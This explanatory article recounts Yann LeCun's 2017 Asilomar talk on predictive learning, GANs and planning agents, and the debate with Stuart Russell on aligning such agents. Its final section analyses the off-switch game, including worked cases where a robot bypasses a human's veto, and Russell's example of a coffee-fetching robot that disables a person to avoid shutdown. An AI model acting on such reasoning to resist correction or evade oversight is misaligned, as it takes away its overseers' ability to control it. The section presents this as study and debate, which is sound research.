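# Yann LeCun's talk at the Beneficial AI 2017 conference in Asilomar

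## What was the Asilomar meeting, and what was LeCun asked to speak about?

The computer scientist Yann LeCun gave a talk called "A Path to AI" on 7 January 2017 at Beneficial AI 2017, a conference at Asilomar in Pacific Grove, California. LeCun was then head of artificial intelligence (AI) research at Facebook. He argued that machines lacked common sense, that they would acquire it by learning to predict what they observe, and that engineers could fix part of a machine's goals in advance and let it learn the rest from people. His audience included many leading builders of AI systems and many of the people most worried about losing control of such systems.

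### The conference

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from powerful technologies, organised the meeting as a sequel to its first conference, held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, in January 2015. Galef's *AI Conference* (2015) describes the Puerto Rico conference as a meeting of AI builders from universities and companies with experts in economics, law and ethics. Its organisers wanted to find research that would increase the benefits of AI and avoid its pitfalls. They kept the press out so that people would speak candidly, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015).

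The meeting two years later had two parts, according to the programme in *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017). It began with a two-day workshop where researchers with grants from the institute presented their progress on problems such as teaching machines human values and verifying that software behaves as intended. The conference itself ran from the evening of Thursday 5 January to midday on Sunday. Friday's sessions covered progress since the Puerto Rico meeting and the economics of automation, Saturday's covered human-level AI and superintelligence (AI that far outstrips people), and Sunday's covered law, policy and ethics. Elon Musk was one of five sponsors. *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018) reports that he had also given the institute $10 million in 2015.

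More than 150 people came. The machine learning researchers included Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Ilya Sutskever, Richard Sutton and Ian Goodfellow. LeCun's slides included Sutton's early system that plans by trying out actions in simulation, and the image-generating technique LeCun thought most promising, which Goodfellow had introduced. The economists included Erik Brynjolfsson and Jeffrey Sachs, and the speakers on law included Ryan Calo and Matt Scherer.

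The safety researchers were a smaller and less established group, though not a marginal one at this meeting. Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, had written *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that did most to introduce AI safety to the public. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook, sat on the organising committee. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Paul Christiano from OpenAI.

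Most of the discussion at the meeting was off the record. The organisers asked participants to observe a "FrieNDA", a friendly version of a non-disclosure agreement, and posted slides and videos only with the speaker's approval. The blogger Scott Alexander, who attended, explains in Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* that the policy discouraged blow-by-blow accounts of who said what, so that nobody had to worry about how others would report their remarks. He shared only general impressions. LeCun approved the release of his slides and a video, so his prepared argument is public.

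### The principles and the mood

Attendees spent some of those lunches on the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, the document people mainly remember the meeting for. The principles cover research funding and culture, then safety, privacy and autonomous weapons, and finally "longer-term issues" such as AI systems that improve themselves. Under the tenth principle, on value alignment, designers should make sure that the goals and behaviour of highly autonomous systems match human values.

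According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the institute's staff wrote the first draft of the principles. They reviewed existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, compiled a long list of opinions on how to manage the technology, and condensed it by looking for overlap. They surveyed attendees before the conference and revised the list heavily. At Asilomar, small groups reviewed the list again, proposed new principles and sometimes wrote competing versions of an old one. The institute then surveyed all attendees on how far they supported each version, and kept the principles that at least 90% of participants supported.

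That threshold excluded any sentence that more than one participant in ten declined to support, leaving wording that people with very different expectations could all accept. Alexander called most of the principles "generic platitudes", but he heard that reactions at the lunch tables ranged from eye-rolling to near blows. Stanford CIS's *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse* quotes Patrick Lin, a philosopher who took part, as telling a reporter that the group was setting standards "in a field that has no cohesive identity".

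The nineteenth principle, "capability caution", advises against strong assumptions about upper limits on what future AI can do, since experts have reached no consensus. Signers disagreed about its implications. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at Louisville, took this as a reason to assume that AI will become maximally capable and to prepare for that. Dan Weld of the University of Washington also signed and agreed with the sentence as written. But in the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview*, he objected to what he took it to imply, that superhuman general AI might arrive very soon and that people should worry about it now. He thought job losses and terrorists with AI tools were far more urgent. He had been "a little bit torn" about signing, but did so because he liked the spirit of the list.

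So a signature showed that a researcher supported the document's general direction, but not that they expected superintelligence, thought the danger was near, or had any particular view of how to align a machine. LeCun is not among the signatories whom the institute quoted that January, which leaves open whether he signed. Either way, his slides are much better evidence of what he thought about alignment.

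Bart Selman of Cornell believed there was real agreement behind the document. He told Conn (2017), in *Bart Selman Interview*, that he had seen "much more agreement" about safety than in Puerto Rico, both on its importance and on the responsibility of researchers and companies. As one of the organisers, he may have been a little generous in this comparison. Alexander's account is more sardonic. He thought the conference had done a great job of making it common knowledge that everyone valued alignment research, in a way "not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed". An opinion is common knowledge when each person knows that the others hold it, and knows that they know. One of the best-received talks, on "breaking the taboo", described a postdoc who had hidden his interest in AI safety from his professor, then learned that the professor was hiding the same interest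 from everyone else. For people in that position, a room full of famous researchers applauding the subject changed what they could say at work, whatever those researchers privately believed.

### The Saturday morning session

LeCun spoke on the Saturday, in a session called "Creating human-level AI" that ran from nine until noon. The organisers asked the speakers whether human-level AI will happen and, if so, when and how; which obstacles remain; and how engineers can make future systems more robust than today's, so that they do what people want without crashing, malfunctioning or being hacked. Hassabis spoke first, then the futurist Ray Kurzweil of Google, then LeCun. Hassabis and LeCun then joined a panel with Bengio, Anca Dragan of Berkeley, Guru Banavar of IBM, Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute, Tom Gruber of Apple and Jürgen Schmidhuber of the Swiss AI Lab. Bengio had given a talk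 on the same subject the day before, with slides titled *Creating Human-Level AI* (Bengio, 2017).

The organisers scheduled the superintelligence session for the afternoon, and LeCun had no part in its talks or panels. Metz describes the session's best-known moment, when a moderator asked nine panellists in turn whether superintelligence was possible. Each said yes until Musk, who said "No" and got a laugh because everyone knew he thought it both possible and very dangerous.

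LeCun came to the session with a high reputation and known views on AI safety. At AT&T Bell Laboratories he had developed convolutional networks, the layered pattern-recognition systems behind much of modern computer vision. He had directed Facebook's AI research since late 2013 while keeping a part-time professorship at New York University, according to the Simons Foundation's *Yann LeCun*. (He was later chief AI scientist at Meta, Facebook's parent company, until 2025, and now chairs his own company, AMI Labs, according to Dartmouth's *Yann LeCun*.) In November 2014 he attended a dinner hosted by Mark Zuckerberg at which the Facebook side tried and failed to talk Musk out of his fears about AI. LeCun took safety seriously, and he helped to found the Partnership on AI, where companies and civil society groups discuss how to deploy the technology. But he thought of safety as an engineer thinks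 of reliability. In Axios' *Facebook's Yann LeCun* he compares the work to learning how to build aeroplanes that do not crash, and dismisses the idea that machines will try to take over the world.

### Three ways for a machine to learn

The talk depends on a distinction between three kinds of machine learning.

In supervised learning, a machine learns from examples that people have labelled with the right answer. Facebook (2016), in a set of short explainers with LeCun, gives the example of telling a car from a dog. The machine classifies a photograph. An algorithm then compares its answer with the label, works out how each of the machine's internal settings contributed to the error, and adjusts each one slightly to reduce it. After training on very many photographs, the machine can classify pictures it has never seen. Most practical AI in 2017 worked this way. LeCun put the share at something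 like 95% of applications in a lecture that November, according to Vodrahalli's (2017) notes, *The Power and Limits of Deep Learning and AI*.

Reinforcement learning does not use labels. The machine tries things and occasionally receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it is doing but does not show what it should have done instead. LeCun uses learning to drive to illustrate the method's inefficiency. A person learns in about 15 hours without crashing, he says in O'Reilly's *Chapter 6. YANN LECUN*, whereas a car using the reinforcement learning of the time would have to drive off a cliff 10,000 times before it learned how not to.

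In predictive learning, a machine learns to fill in a hidden part of the data from the rest, so it needs neither labels nor rewards. If someone pauses a film just as a glass slides off a table, most viewers can predict what happens next, and pressing play shows whether they were right. A machine can practise the same way on any video, or on any text with words missing, because the hidden part is the correct answer. LeCun used "predictive" and "unsupervised" learning interchangeably in 2017; the usual name today is self-supervised learning.

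### The talk in brief

LeCun begins *A Path to AI* with the claim that machines lack common sense, by which he means the ability to fill in blanks: to infer what is out of sight, what happened before, or what will follow from an action. He argues that people get this ability mostly by watching the world, and that labels and rewards carry too little information for a machine to learn it from them. He therefore calls predictive learning "the missing link". A machine that learned this way would have a world model, an internal simulator of how things change, which it could use to test possible actions before taking one. It would choose the action with the lowest predicted cost, and the last slides propose a way to align that cost with human values. LeCun acknowledged that the central part did not work yet, writing of his group's attempts to predict video that "we are far from a complete solution".

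LeCun answered the organisers' questions unevenly. He dealt at length with how to build human-level AI and with the main obstacle to it. On robustness he offered only the proposal about human values, and his slides contain nothing about crashes or hackers. Weld named the talk as a highlight because he had not heard before how LeCun meant to get from a deep neural network to a complete agent.

LeCun also put no date on any of this in his slides. Three months later he told the Wall Street Journal that researchers were still decades away from machines that match human intelligence, and "certainly far from superhuman AI", according to *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away From Matching* (Castellanos, 2017). His estimate was less contrarian than the headline suggests. Futurism's *What is AI?* reports that most of the AI researchers at the Puerto Rico meeting had guessed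 that human-level AI would come before 2060, which is also compatible with "decades". Expert opinion varied widely. *The Future of AI* (Tegmark, 2016) describes a symposium that LeCun organised in New York in January 2016, where Hassabis hoped for major progress within decades, Selman reported that a good number of researchers could foresee systems with 90% of human intelligence on a similar timescale, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft warned that human-level AI might be quite far off.

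LeCun got a shorter-term forecast wrong. In January 2016 he said that a machine able to beat a professional at the board game Go was unlikely to exist. Two weeks later, Metz writes, DeepMind revealed that it had one. The mistake concerned a single game, and many other leading researchers had also expected Go to take another decade, so it is weak evidence about the reliability of his estimate for human-level AI. That estimate probably rested on his list of unsolved problems. In a September 2016 essay, summarised in O'Reilly's *Yann LeCun*, he wrote that significant progress would need breakthroughs in reasoning, attention and memory of past events, and he listed predictive learning first.

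## Why did LeCun think human-level AI had to learn by prediction?

LeCun was making this case before Asilomar. The abstract of his November 2016 seminar at Carnegie Mellon, which Robohub published, describes unsupervised learning as what "some of us" see as the key to common sense. At Asilomar in January 2017, he made the claim without that qualification.

### From common sense to prediction

LeCun illustrates common sense with the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too large". Readers take "it" to mean the trophy, but if "large" is changed to "small", they take it to mean the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both versions, so readers must be relying on their knowledge that a big object won't fit in a small container. Researchers call such sentences Winograd schemas and use them to test machines. LeCun's other example is "Mike picked up his bag and left the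 room", from which readers infer that the bag left the room too.

In both examples readers fill in a blank. LeCun's list of blanks includes the blind spot in the visual field, past events, and the series of actions that would produce a desired result. People fill in what is missing by using a model of how the world works. Animals and young children build much of that model without a teacher. They learn that space has depth, that unsupported things fall, and that objects still exist when out of sight. LeCun concludes that a machine could build such a model in the same way, through predictive learning.

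If memory and planning count as filling in blanks, a perfect predictor has common sense almost by definition. It is unclear whether training an imperfect machine to predict will give it knowledge of the world or only a stock of shortcuts. The day before, Bengio had described image classifiers that use one such shortcut, reporting an animal because the background is green. A predictor can exploit regularities like that too.

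### The information argument

LeCun preferred prediction mainly because he thought labels and rewards supplied too little information. He quoted Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, who estimated in 2014 that the brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections that change as it learns, and that a person lives for about 10⁹ seconds. To set the strength of every synapse, the brain would therefore need about 100,000 pieces of information per second. Hinton thought that only perception, including the sense of one's own body, could supply so much. Even if a parent named one object per second, day and night, and each name carried ten bits (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question), the child would get only one ten-thousandth of the information needed.

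LeCun makes the same comparison for machines:

- A reward carries a few bits and arrives only once in a while.
- A label that picks one category out of 1,000 carries about 10 bits, because ten yes-or-no questions can separate 1,024 possibilities. More detailed labels can carry up to 10,000 bits, by LeCun's estimate.
- A short piece of video carries millions. A colour frame of 256 by 256 pixels, with three colour values per pixel and eight bits per value, takes up about 1.57 million bits, so a machine that predicts five frames has about 7.9 million raw bits to check itself against.

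LeCun compared learning to a cake in which reinforcement learning is the cherry, supervised learning is the icing, and predictive learning is the *génoise*, the sponge that makes up nearly all of it. He added that this was "not a jab at RL", since his laboratory used reinforcement learning and had won a 2016 competition with it in the video game Doom. He complained that reinforcement learning without a world model works in games but "doesn't really work in the real world".

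Hinton later gave a reason to doubt the counting step. In a 2022 conversation with the psychologist Stephen Hanson, he said that very large networks work surprisingly well with far more adjustable settings than data. He had used a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits to train a network with roughly half a billion settings, and it learned to read them. He chose that size to match the brain's ratio of synapses to glances. Each label names one of ten digits and so carries about 3.3 bits. Together the labels supplied around 200,000 bits, or one for every 2,500 settings. A network evidently does not need one piece of information per connection, although understanding the world is a far broader task than reading digits and may well need richer data.

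The other weakness is in counting bits. LeCun notes on his own slide that the bits in a video are "unreliable". Many are also redundant, since each frame is nearly a copy of the one before, and many record unpredictable, unimportant details such as the flicker of leaves. Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, argued that a model wastes capacity if it has to reproduce all this detail, because the category of the object in a picture may take only 10 bits to specify. They trained a network on recorded speech to pick out a compressed summary of the upcoming sound from a set of decoys, then tested whether a simple classifier could recognise speech sounds from what the network had learned. When the network was trained to predict only 20 milliseconds ahead, the classifier scored 28.5%, barely above the 27.6% it got from an untrained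 network. When the network was trained to predict up to 120 milliseconds ahead, the classifier scored 64.6%. The recordings were the same, so the choice of what to predict made the difference. Over very short intervals a network can predict well just because sound changes smoothly, but over longer ones it has to track something more like the structure of speech.

*Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2024) later provided an even more direct test for images. It split small photographs into components and ranked them by how much of the variation between pixels each one explained. A classifier given only the top components, which explained 90% of the variation, named the object correctly 45% of the time. One given only the bottom components, which explained 20%, was correct 55% of the time. A network that learns to reproduce pixels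 learns the top components first because they reduce its error fastest, so it learns the more useful ones last. The pattern did not hold for pictures without a background, where the object accounts for most of the variation.

LeCun still makes the quantitative argument, but with different numbers. In lecture slides, LeCun (2024) calculated that a four-year-old has taken in 1.1 × 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, about 50 times as much as the text used to train a large language model. In 2026, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he put both amounts at roughly 10¹⁴ bytes. His conclusion stayed the same even though the ratio fell from about 50 to about 1, so that conclusion must rest mostly on what video contains rather than how much there is. The information argument is good evidence that labels and rewards carry too little information to teach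 a machine everything it needs, but much weaker evidence that predicting raw video would do so.

### Falling blocks

LeCun presented PhysNet, a network from his own laboratory, to show that networks could learn to predict physical events. Lerer, Gross and Fergus described it in *Learning Physical Intuition of Block Towers by Example* (2016). They used a video-game engine to simulate 180,000 towers of two, three or four coloured cubes, with random positions, lighting and camera angles. From a single picture of a tower, PhysNet had to estimate how likely the tower was to fall and map where each block would be up to four seconds later.

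PhysNet was right 89.1% of the time about whether simulated towers it had not seen before would fall, where guessing would give 50%. On 493 stacks of real wooden cubes, it was right 66.7% of the time. Ten people judged 100 pictures each, after practising on 50. PhysNet beat the best of them on the simulated towers and roughly matched them on the real ones. When the researchers left four-block towers out of its training, its accuracy on those towers fell only from 84.7% to 77.3%, so it had not simply memorised arrangements.

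But PhysNet had more to learn from than watching. The simulator supplied the right answer for each tower, including the exact outline of every block. The network also started from settings that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that people had labelled. Without this head start, a similar network did equally well on simulated towers, but its accuracy on real ones dropped from 69.0% to 59.2%. So PhysNet showed that a network can learn some physics from examples, but left open whether unlabelled video would be enough.

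PhysNet also learned very little physics for the amount of training it needed. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) objects that it took between 100,000 and 200,000 scenes to learn to answer one question about one kind of toy. Researchers dispute whether it judged towers as people do. Lerer and colleagues found that its confidence correlated fairly well with that of their human subjects (0.69 and 0.45 on the two kinds of tower). But *The Acquisition of Physical Knowledge in Generative Neural Networks* (2023) cites a comparison from which researchers concluded that such networks become more accurate than people but understand physics differently.

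When PhysNet could not predict which way a tower would fall, it spread its map of the blocks over a wide area. This was sensible because PhysNet gives a probability for each pixel. A network that has to output an actual picture cannot represent uncertainty this way.

### Why uncertain predictions come out blurred

Suppose that some quantity will turn out to be either −1 or +1, with equal probability, and a machine must name a single number *g* in advance. Engineers usually penalise the square of the error. The average penalty is then

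½(*g* − 1)² + ½(*g* + 1)² = *g*² + 1,

which is lowest when *g* is 0. A machine that guesses +1 is right half the time and pays 2 on average. A machine that guesses 0 is never right and pays only 1, so training pushes it towards an outcome that cannot happen.

In video, the same thing happens at every pixel. If a pixel will be either black or white, the safest prediction is grey, and if a person might step left or right, the safest prediction is a faint smear on both sides. The blur gets worse the further ahead the machine predicts, because more outcomes are possible. Mathieu, Couprie and LeCun (2015) point out in *Deep multi-scale video prediction beyond mean square error* that penalising the absolute size of the error instead of its square reduces the blur but doesn't remove it.

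One remedy is to have the machine give a probability for every possible outcome. This works for text, because a machine can score every word in its vocabulary. There are far too many possible video frames to score, and LeCun says in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that nobody knows how to represent a useful distribution over them. He had concentrated on video anyway because he believed that "if we can do video, we can do everything".

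### Generative adversarial networks

LeCun's preferred remedy in 2017 was the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a second network learns to tell good predictions from bad ones. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, compare the two networks to counterfeiters and police. The generator, *G*, turns random numbers *z* into fake samples. The discriminator, *D*, looks at a sample *x* and estimates the probability that it is real. They compete over one quantity:

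$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The symbol 𝔼 means an average, over real samples in the first term and over random inputs in the second. The first term is high when *D* recognises real samples as real, and the second is high when it recognises fakes as fake. The discriminator tries to make the total as large as possible and the generator tries to make it as small as possible. Training alternates between them:

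1. Draw a batch of real samples, and have the generator produce a batch of fakes.
2. Adjust the discriminator slightly so that it separates the two batches better.
3. Draw new random numbers, and adjust the generator slightly so that the discriminator takes more of its fakes for real.
4. Repeat with fresh batches.

In the example with −1 and +1, a generator that always outputs 0 now does badly, because 0 never occurs in the real data and the discriminator soon learns to reject it. A generator that always outputs +1 does better, but +1 is then twice as common among the fakes as among the real samples, so the best possible discriminator gives it only a one-in-three chance of being real. The generator can improve by sometimes producing −1. Once it produces each value half the time, neither the generator nor the discriminator can improve further, and the discriminator can only give every sample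 a one-in-two chance of being real.

Real training may never reach that point. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains that the proof of convergence assumes the two players can change their behaviour freely, but engineers can only adjust the settings of particular networks. Goodfellow and colleagues warned of "the Helvetica scenario", in which the generator turns many different random inputs into the same output.

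LeCun adapted the design to prediction. His generator receives the past frames as well as random numbers, and his discriminator receives the past frames with either the actual future or the predicted one. Changing the random numbers should produce a different plausible future. Following *Energy-based Generative Adversarial Network* (2016), his discriminator gives a score instead of a probability, low for real futures and high for predicted ones. He showed still images that this method had generated, including a set of dogs, but these did not test prediction.

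### Predicting video

Mathieu, Couprie and LeCun tested prediction in 2015, in what they believed was the first use of adversarial training on video. They trained networks on small moving patches of sports footage to predict the next frame from the previous four. To get the frame after that, they fed the network its own prediction. They scored the networks on 378 clips of people in action, counting only the parts of the picture that moved. The scores below are in decibels, where higher is better and a gain of three means half the squared error.

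| Method | Next frame | Frame after that |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on squared error | 27.6 | 22.5 |
| Adversarial training added | 30.6 | 26.1 |
| Adversarial training and a penalty for blurred edges | 31.5 | 28.0 |
| The same, with extra training on clips like those in the test | 32.0 | 28.9 |
| Copying the last frame unchanged | 28.6 | 26.3 |
| Shifting pixels along their current path (optical flow) | 31.6 | 28.2 |

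Adversarial training clearly helped, though the table slightly overstates its effect because the adversarial networks were also trained further on larger patches. That extra training alone added 0.5 and 1.5 decibels to another network in the study. Compared with the baselines in the last two rows, a network trained on squared error did worse than no prediction at all, and the best network only just beat optical flow, a method that assumes everything keeps moving as it was and uses no knowledge of people or sport.

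The results were worse over longer stretches. When the researchers had smaller networks predict eight frames at once, the best scored 21.4 on the first frame and 17.7 on the eighth, while copying scored 30.6 and 21.0. Most of the picture in these clips stands still, which probably favours copying. When a network with adversarial training ran on its own output for longer, its pictures stayed realistic but eventually looked nothing like what had happened. This is acceptable if the aim is to produce one plausible future among many, but it makes success hard to measure.

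Two other limits are relevant to LeCun's larger argument. Mathieu and colleagues left the random numbers out of their reported results because adding them had made no difference, so the network predicted only one future for each past. It could not produce alternative futures, as a machine would need to do before choosing an action. They also assumed that a network that predicts better must understand more, and left testing that assumption to future work. These results fit LeCun's concession at Asilomar that a complete solution was far off.

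### Bengio's diagnosis

Bengio agreed with much of this in his talk on the Friday. He said that every industrial success of deep learning relied on supervised learning, and that people are far better than machines at learning without labels. A two-year-old, for example, already knows intuitive physics. He put more autonomous, unsupervised learning first on his list of what was missing. Like LeCun, he wanted machines to plan with predictive models, partly so they could reason about dangerous situations they had rarely or never met.

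Bengio was much less enthusiastic about GANs than LeCun, even though he had helped invent them. LeCun called them "extremely promising" and the key to predicting under uncertainty. Bengio put them at "the current frontier", together with another kind of image generator, but described both as hard to train and still unsatisfactory at extracting abstractions. He worried that a network can learn to produce a convincing picture without discovering the separate causes behind it, such as which objects are present and how they could move. He also showed some impressive high-resolution pictures of volcanoes and birds, but noted that the system behind them was "cheating" by using a lot of labelled data.

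Bengio also doubted that watching would be enough. In his group's ongoing research, the useful parts of a description of the world were those an agent could control independently of each other, such as the position of one object among several. He thought a machine could discover these only by acting. LeCun mentioned that people learn partly by interacting with the world, but both predictive systems he showed had learned from recordings.

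## How did LeCun propose to align such a machine, and did safety researchers agree?

A world model can predict the results of an action, but a machine that plans also needs some measure of which results are good. LeCun called this measure the objective.

### An agent that plans by simulation

LeCun built his system from five components. Perception estimates the current state of the world. A world simulator predicts how that state would change. An actor proposes actions, and a critic predicts what they will cost. The objective measures the cost itself, which is low when the agent is "happy". The system chooses an action in five steps:

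1. Perception estimates the state of the world.
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions.
3. The simulator predicts the state that would follow each action in turn.
4. The critic estimates the cost of the predicted states.
5. The actor adjusts its proposal to lower the total, and the system acts once it has found a cheap enough plan.

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, later wrote this down as a formula. If *s*ₜ is the state at step *t*, *a*ₜ the action and *C* the cost, the planner looks for the actions that minimise

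$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} C(s_t), \qquad \text{where } s_{t+1} = \mathrm{Pred}(s_t, a_t).$$

The agent carries out only the first action or the first few, observes the world again, and makes a new plan. Control engineers have used this method since the 1950s. LeCun's agent differs in that it would learn its simulator and part of its cost function.

Suppose a robot is carrying a pan of boiling water across a kitchen where a child is playing. A good simulator would predict that the shortest path ends in a collision. The robot will take the longer path only if its objective penalizes scalding the child more than losing a few seconds. Better prediction makes the robot better at optimizing whatever its objective measures, so nearly all of the alignment problem in this design lies in the objective.

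### Instinct and trained values

LeCun split the objective into two parts. The first is a hardwired "safeguard", which he called the instinct. The second is trainable and estimates how good the machine's human trainers would consider each situation. The split is sensible because engineers can write down a few prohibitions but could never list everything that people care about. But LeCun's slides included no example of a safeguard and no rule for resolving conflicts between the two parts.

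He proposed to train the second part by inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring what someone is trying to achieve from how they behave. His version reuses the contest between two networks that he favoured for video prediction. The agent plays the generator, the trainable objective plays the discriminator, and the trainer's behaviour serves as the real data:

1. A trainer performs a task, and the system records the trainer's actions.
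2. The agent attempts the same kind of task, choosing the actions that its current objective scores as cheapest.
3. An algorithm adjusts the objective to tell the two apart, so that the trainer's actions cost less and the agent's cost more.
4. The agent plans or trains against the new objective, and its behaviour moves closer to the trainer's.
5. The cycle repeats until the objective can no longer separate them.

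The method is very appealing because nobody has to put the trainer's values into words. But if training fully succeeds, the agent learns to imitate its trainer and the objective gives everything the same score, like the discriminator at the end of ideal GAN training. The objective can then no longer rank actions in a new situation. If engineers stop training earlier, the objective still ranks actions, but it also still contains errors, and a planner that searches for the lowest cost will tend to find them.

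### What Russell added

On the slide about human values, LeCun noted that "for once" he was agreeing with Stuart Russell, who had spoken the morning before. In *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell complained that AI, economics and control theory all assume that somebody supplies the right objective from outside, though people can supply the wrong one, as King Midas did. Russell proposed instead that the robot's only objective is to realise human values as fully as possible, that it starts out uncertain what those values are, and that human behaviour is the best source of information about them.

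LeCun clearly shared the third idea. His slides contain nothing like the second, but he devoted only two pages to alignment, at the end of a talk about something else, so the omission doesn't mean he rejected it.

LeCun and Russell also differed on how a machine should learn from human behaviour. LeCun's trainer supplies examples for the machine to copy. Russell described a game in which a person and a robot want the same outcome but only the person knows what it is, so the robot gains by asking questions and the person gains by teaching. In an example from a later version of Russell's talk, a person values a paperclip at 49 cents and a staple at 51 cents, and the robot does not know this. The person first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Two staples are worth the most at first, $1.02, but the robot would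 infer a strong preference for staples and make 90 of them, for a total of $46.92. If the person makes one of each, worth $1.00, the robot makes 50 of each and the total is $51. The person gives up two cents at first and ends up about four dollars ahead, because the robot infers that the two items are worth about the same to the person. A robot that only learned to copy its trainer would not make that inference.

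### The off-switch game

Uncertainty about values matters most when somebody wants to turn the machine off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-authored, analysed this case. A robot considering an action can act immediately, bypassing the person in charge, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off.

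Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6, and −10 with probability 0.4. Its expected values are:

- Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.
- Switching itself off: 0.
- Waiting for a person who knows which case is true: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the person allows the good action and blocks the bad one.

The robot gains 4 by leaving the switch alone. If it were certain that the action was worth +10, it would get 10 whether it acted or waited. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that a robot that thinks its action could be either good or bad for a rational person always does better to wait.

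This exposes a gap in LeCun's design. With an objective that outputs one number per outcome, the agent would score the action at its average, +2, and go ahead. To calculate the value of waiting, it must also represent the two possibilities behind the average and predict how the person would respond to each.

The theorem assumes that the person judges well. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e* in either case, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, which falls below 2 once *e* exceeds 0.4. If the robot is 99% sure that its action is good, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10*e*, so an error rate above 1% is enough to make it bypass the switch. In this simple case, the robot should defer only while the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. That is the right result for a self-driving car carrying a toddler, an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, but it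 is less reassuring when adults are in charge of a machine that is very confident and slightly mistaken. Russell's workshop slides from two days before the talk, *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI*, list people's failings as teachers, including that they are irrational, inconsistent and weak-willed.

The person must also know enough. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, again with Russell, gave the two players different information. In their example a person wants to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the program it has obtained is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the program has these values:

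| Computer | Old program | New program |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a person with version 1.0 should refuse, since the average value in that case is −1, and a person with version 2.0 should agree. The expected value is then 1, but it rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old programs without asking and asks only about new ones. So even a well-meaning assistant with a perfectly rational user should sometimes bypass the user's veto. Garber and colleagues also found cases where giving the person more information makes the assistant defer less. Russell's principle gives a machine a reason to accept correction, but that reason is weaker when the machine knows things that people do not.

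### The argument about coffee

Russell and LeCun disagreed more openly about why a machine would resist correction. In his Asilomar slides, Russell argued that staying in existence and acquiring resources improve the odds of achieving almost any goal: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Staying switched on is therefore an instrumental goal, which a machine can acquire without anyone programming it in. LeCun had long maintained that robots would have no drive to survive or dominate unless people built it in.

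In 2019, LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published an article called "Don't Fear the Terminator", in which they wrote that intelligence does not create a drive for domination "any more than horns do". Russell disagreed in the Facebook thread that followed, which is preserved in a LessWrong post, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He described a toy problem in which a robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee, a person might switch it off, and a button disables the person. The best solution always includes pressing the button, however small the risk of being switched off, and the robot needs no hatred or survival instinct to do so.

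LeCun replied that he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in "a fantasy world" where people clever enough to build superintelligence gave it "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He argued that the robot would have no reason to preserve itself once it had delivered the coffee, that only a very stupid designer would leave out safeguards, and that designers could add terms to the objective when they saw bad behaviour. He added that even a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack, and that a second machine built only to stop the first would win because specialists beat generalists.

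The first point holds for errands but not for the agent in LeCun's own talk, which minimises its long-term cost and so never finishes. Zador supported the fourth point by arguing that attacking people would be risky because they would retaliate, and that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its switch instead. Russell answered that he wants to avoid a robot nobody can switch off. Bengio read Russell as worried that defensive robots could themselves be misaligned, and armed. LeCun compared these robots to a police force with jurisdiction only over other machines.

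The second and third points were central to the disagreement. Francesca Rossi of IBM also asked why anyone would build machines that were not aligned with human values. Russell answered that people do so all the time, for example when a social network maximises clicks. LeCun said that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had since stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. He took this as evidence that companies correct bad objectives, while Russell took it as evidence that they deploy them. Each was partly right. Even a competent company gave a bad objective to a system that reached billions of people, but it could fix the mistake because the system had no way to resist. A machine that plans ahead may be different, because changing its objective will usually make it do worse by the old one. It therefore has the same reason to prevent the change as it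 has to stay switched on.

Bengio thought that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of fixing the problem, but that Russell would not accept the remaining risk to humanity. Bengio also doubted LeCun's suggestion that powerful AI systems could set the objectives of other AI systems, "sort of like the discriminator in GANs". Discriminators tend to be biased, he said, and a generator that optimises against a fixed one ends up producing a single kind of output. By the end, LeCun suggested he and Russell might agree that nobody can foresee every effect of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update objectives and do so when harm appears. He still thought it very unlikely that anyone would accidentally build a dangerous machine whose objective could not be changed.

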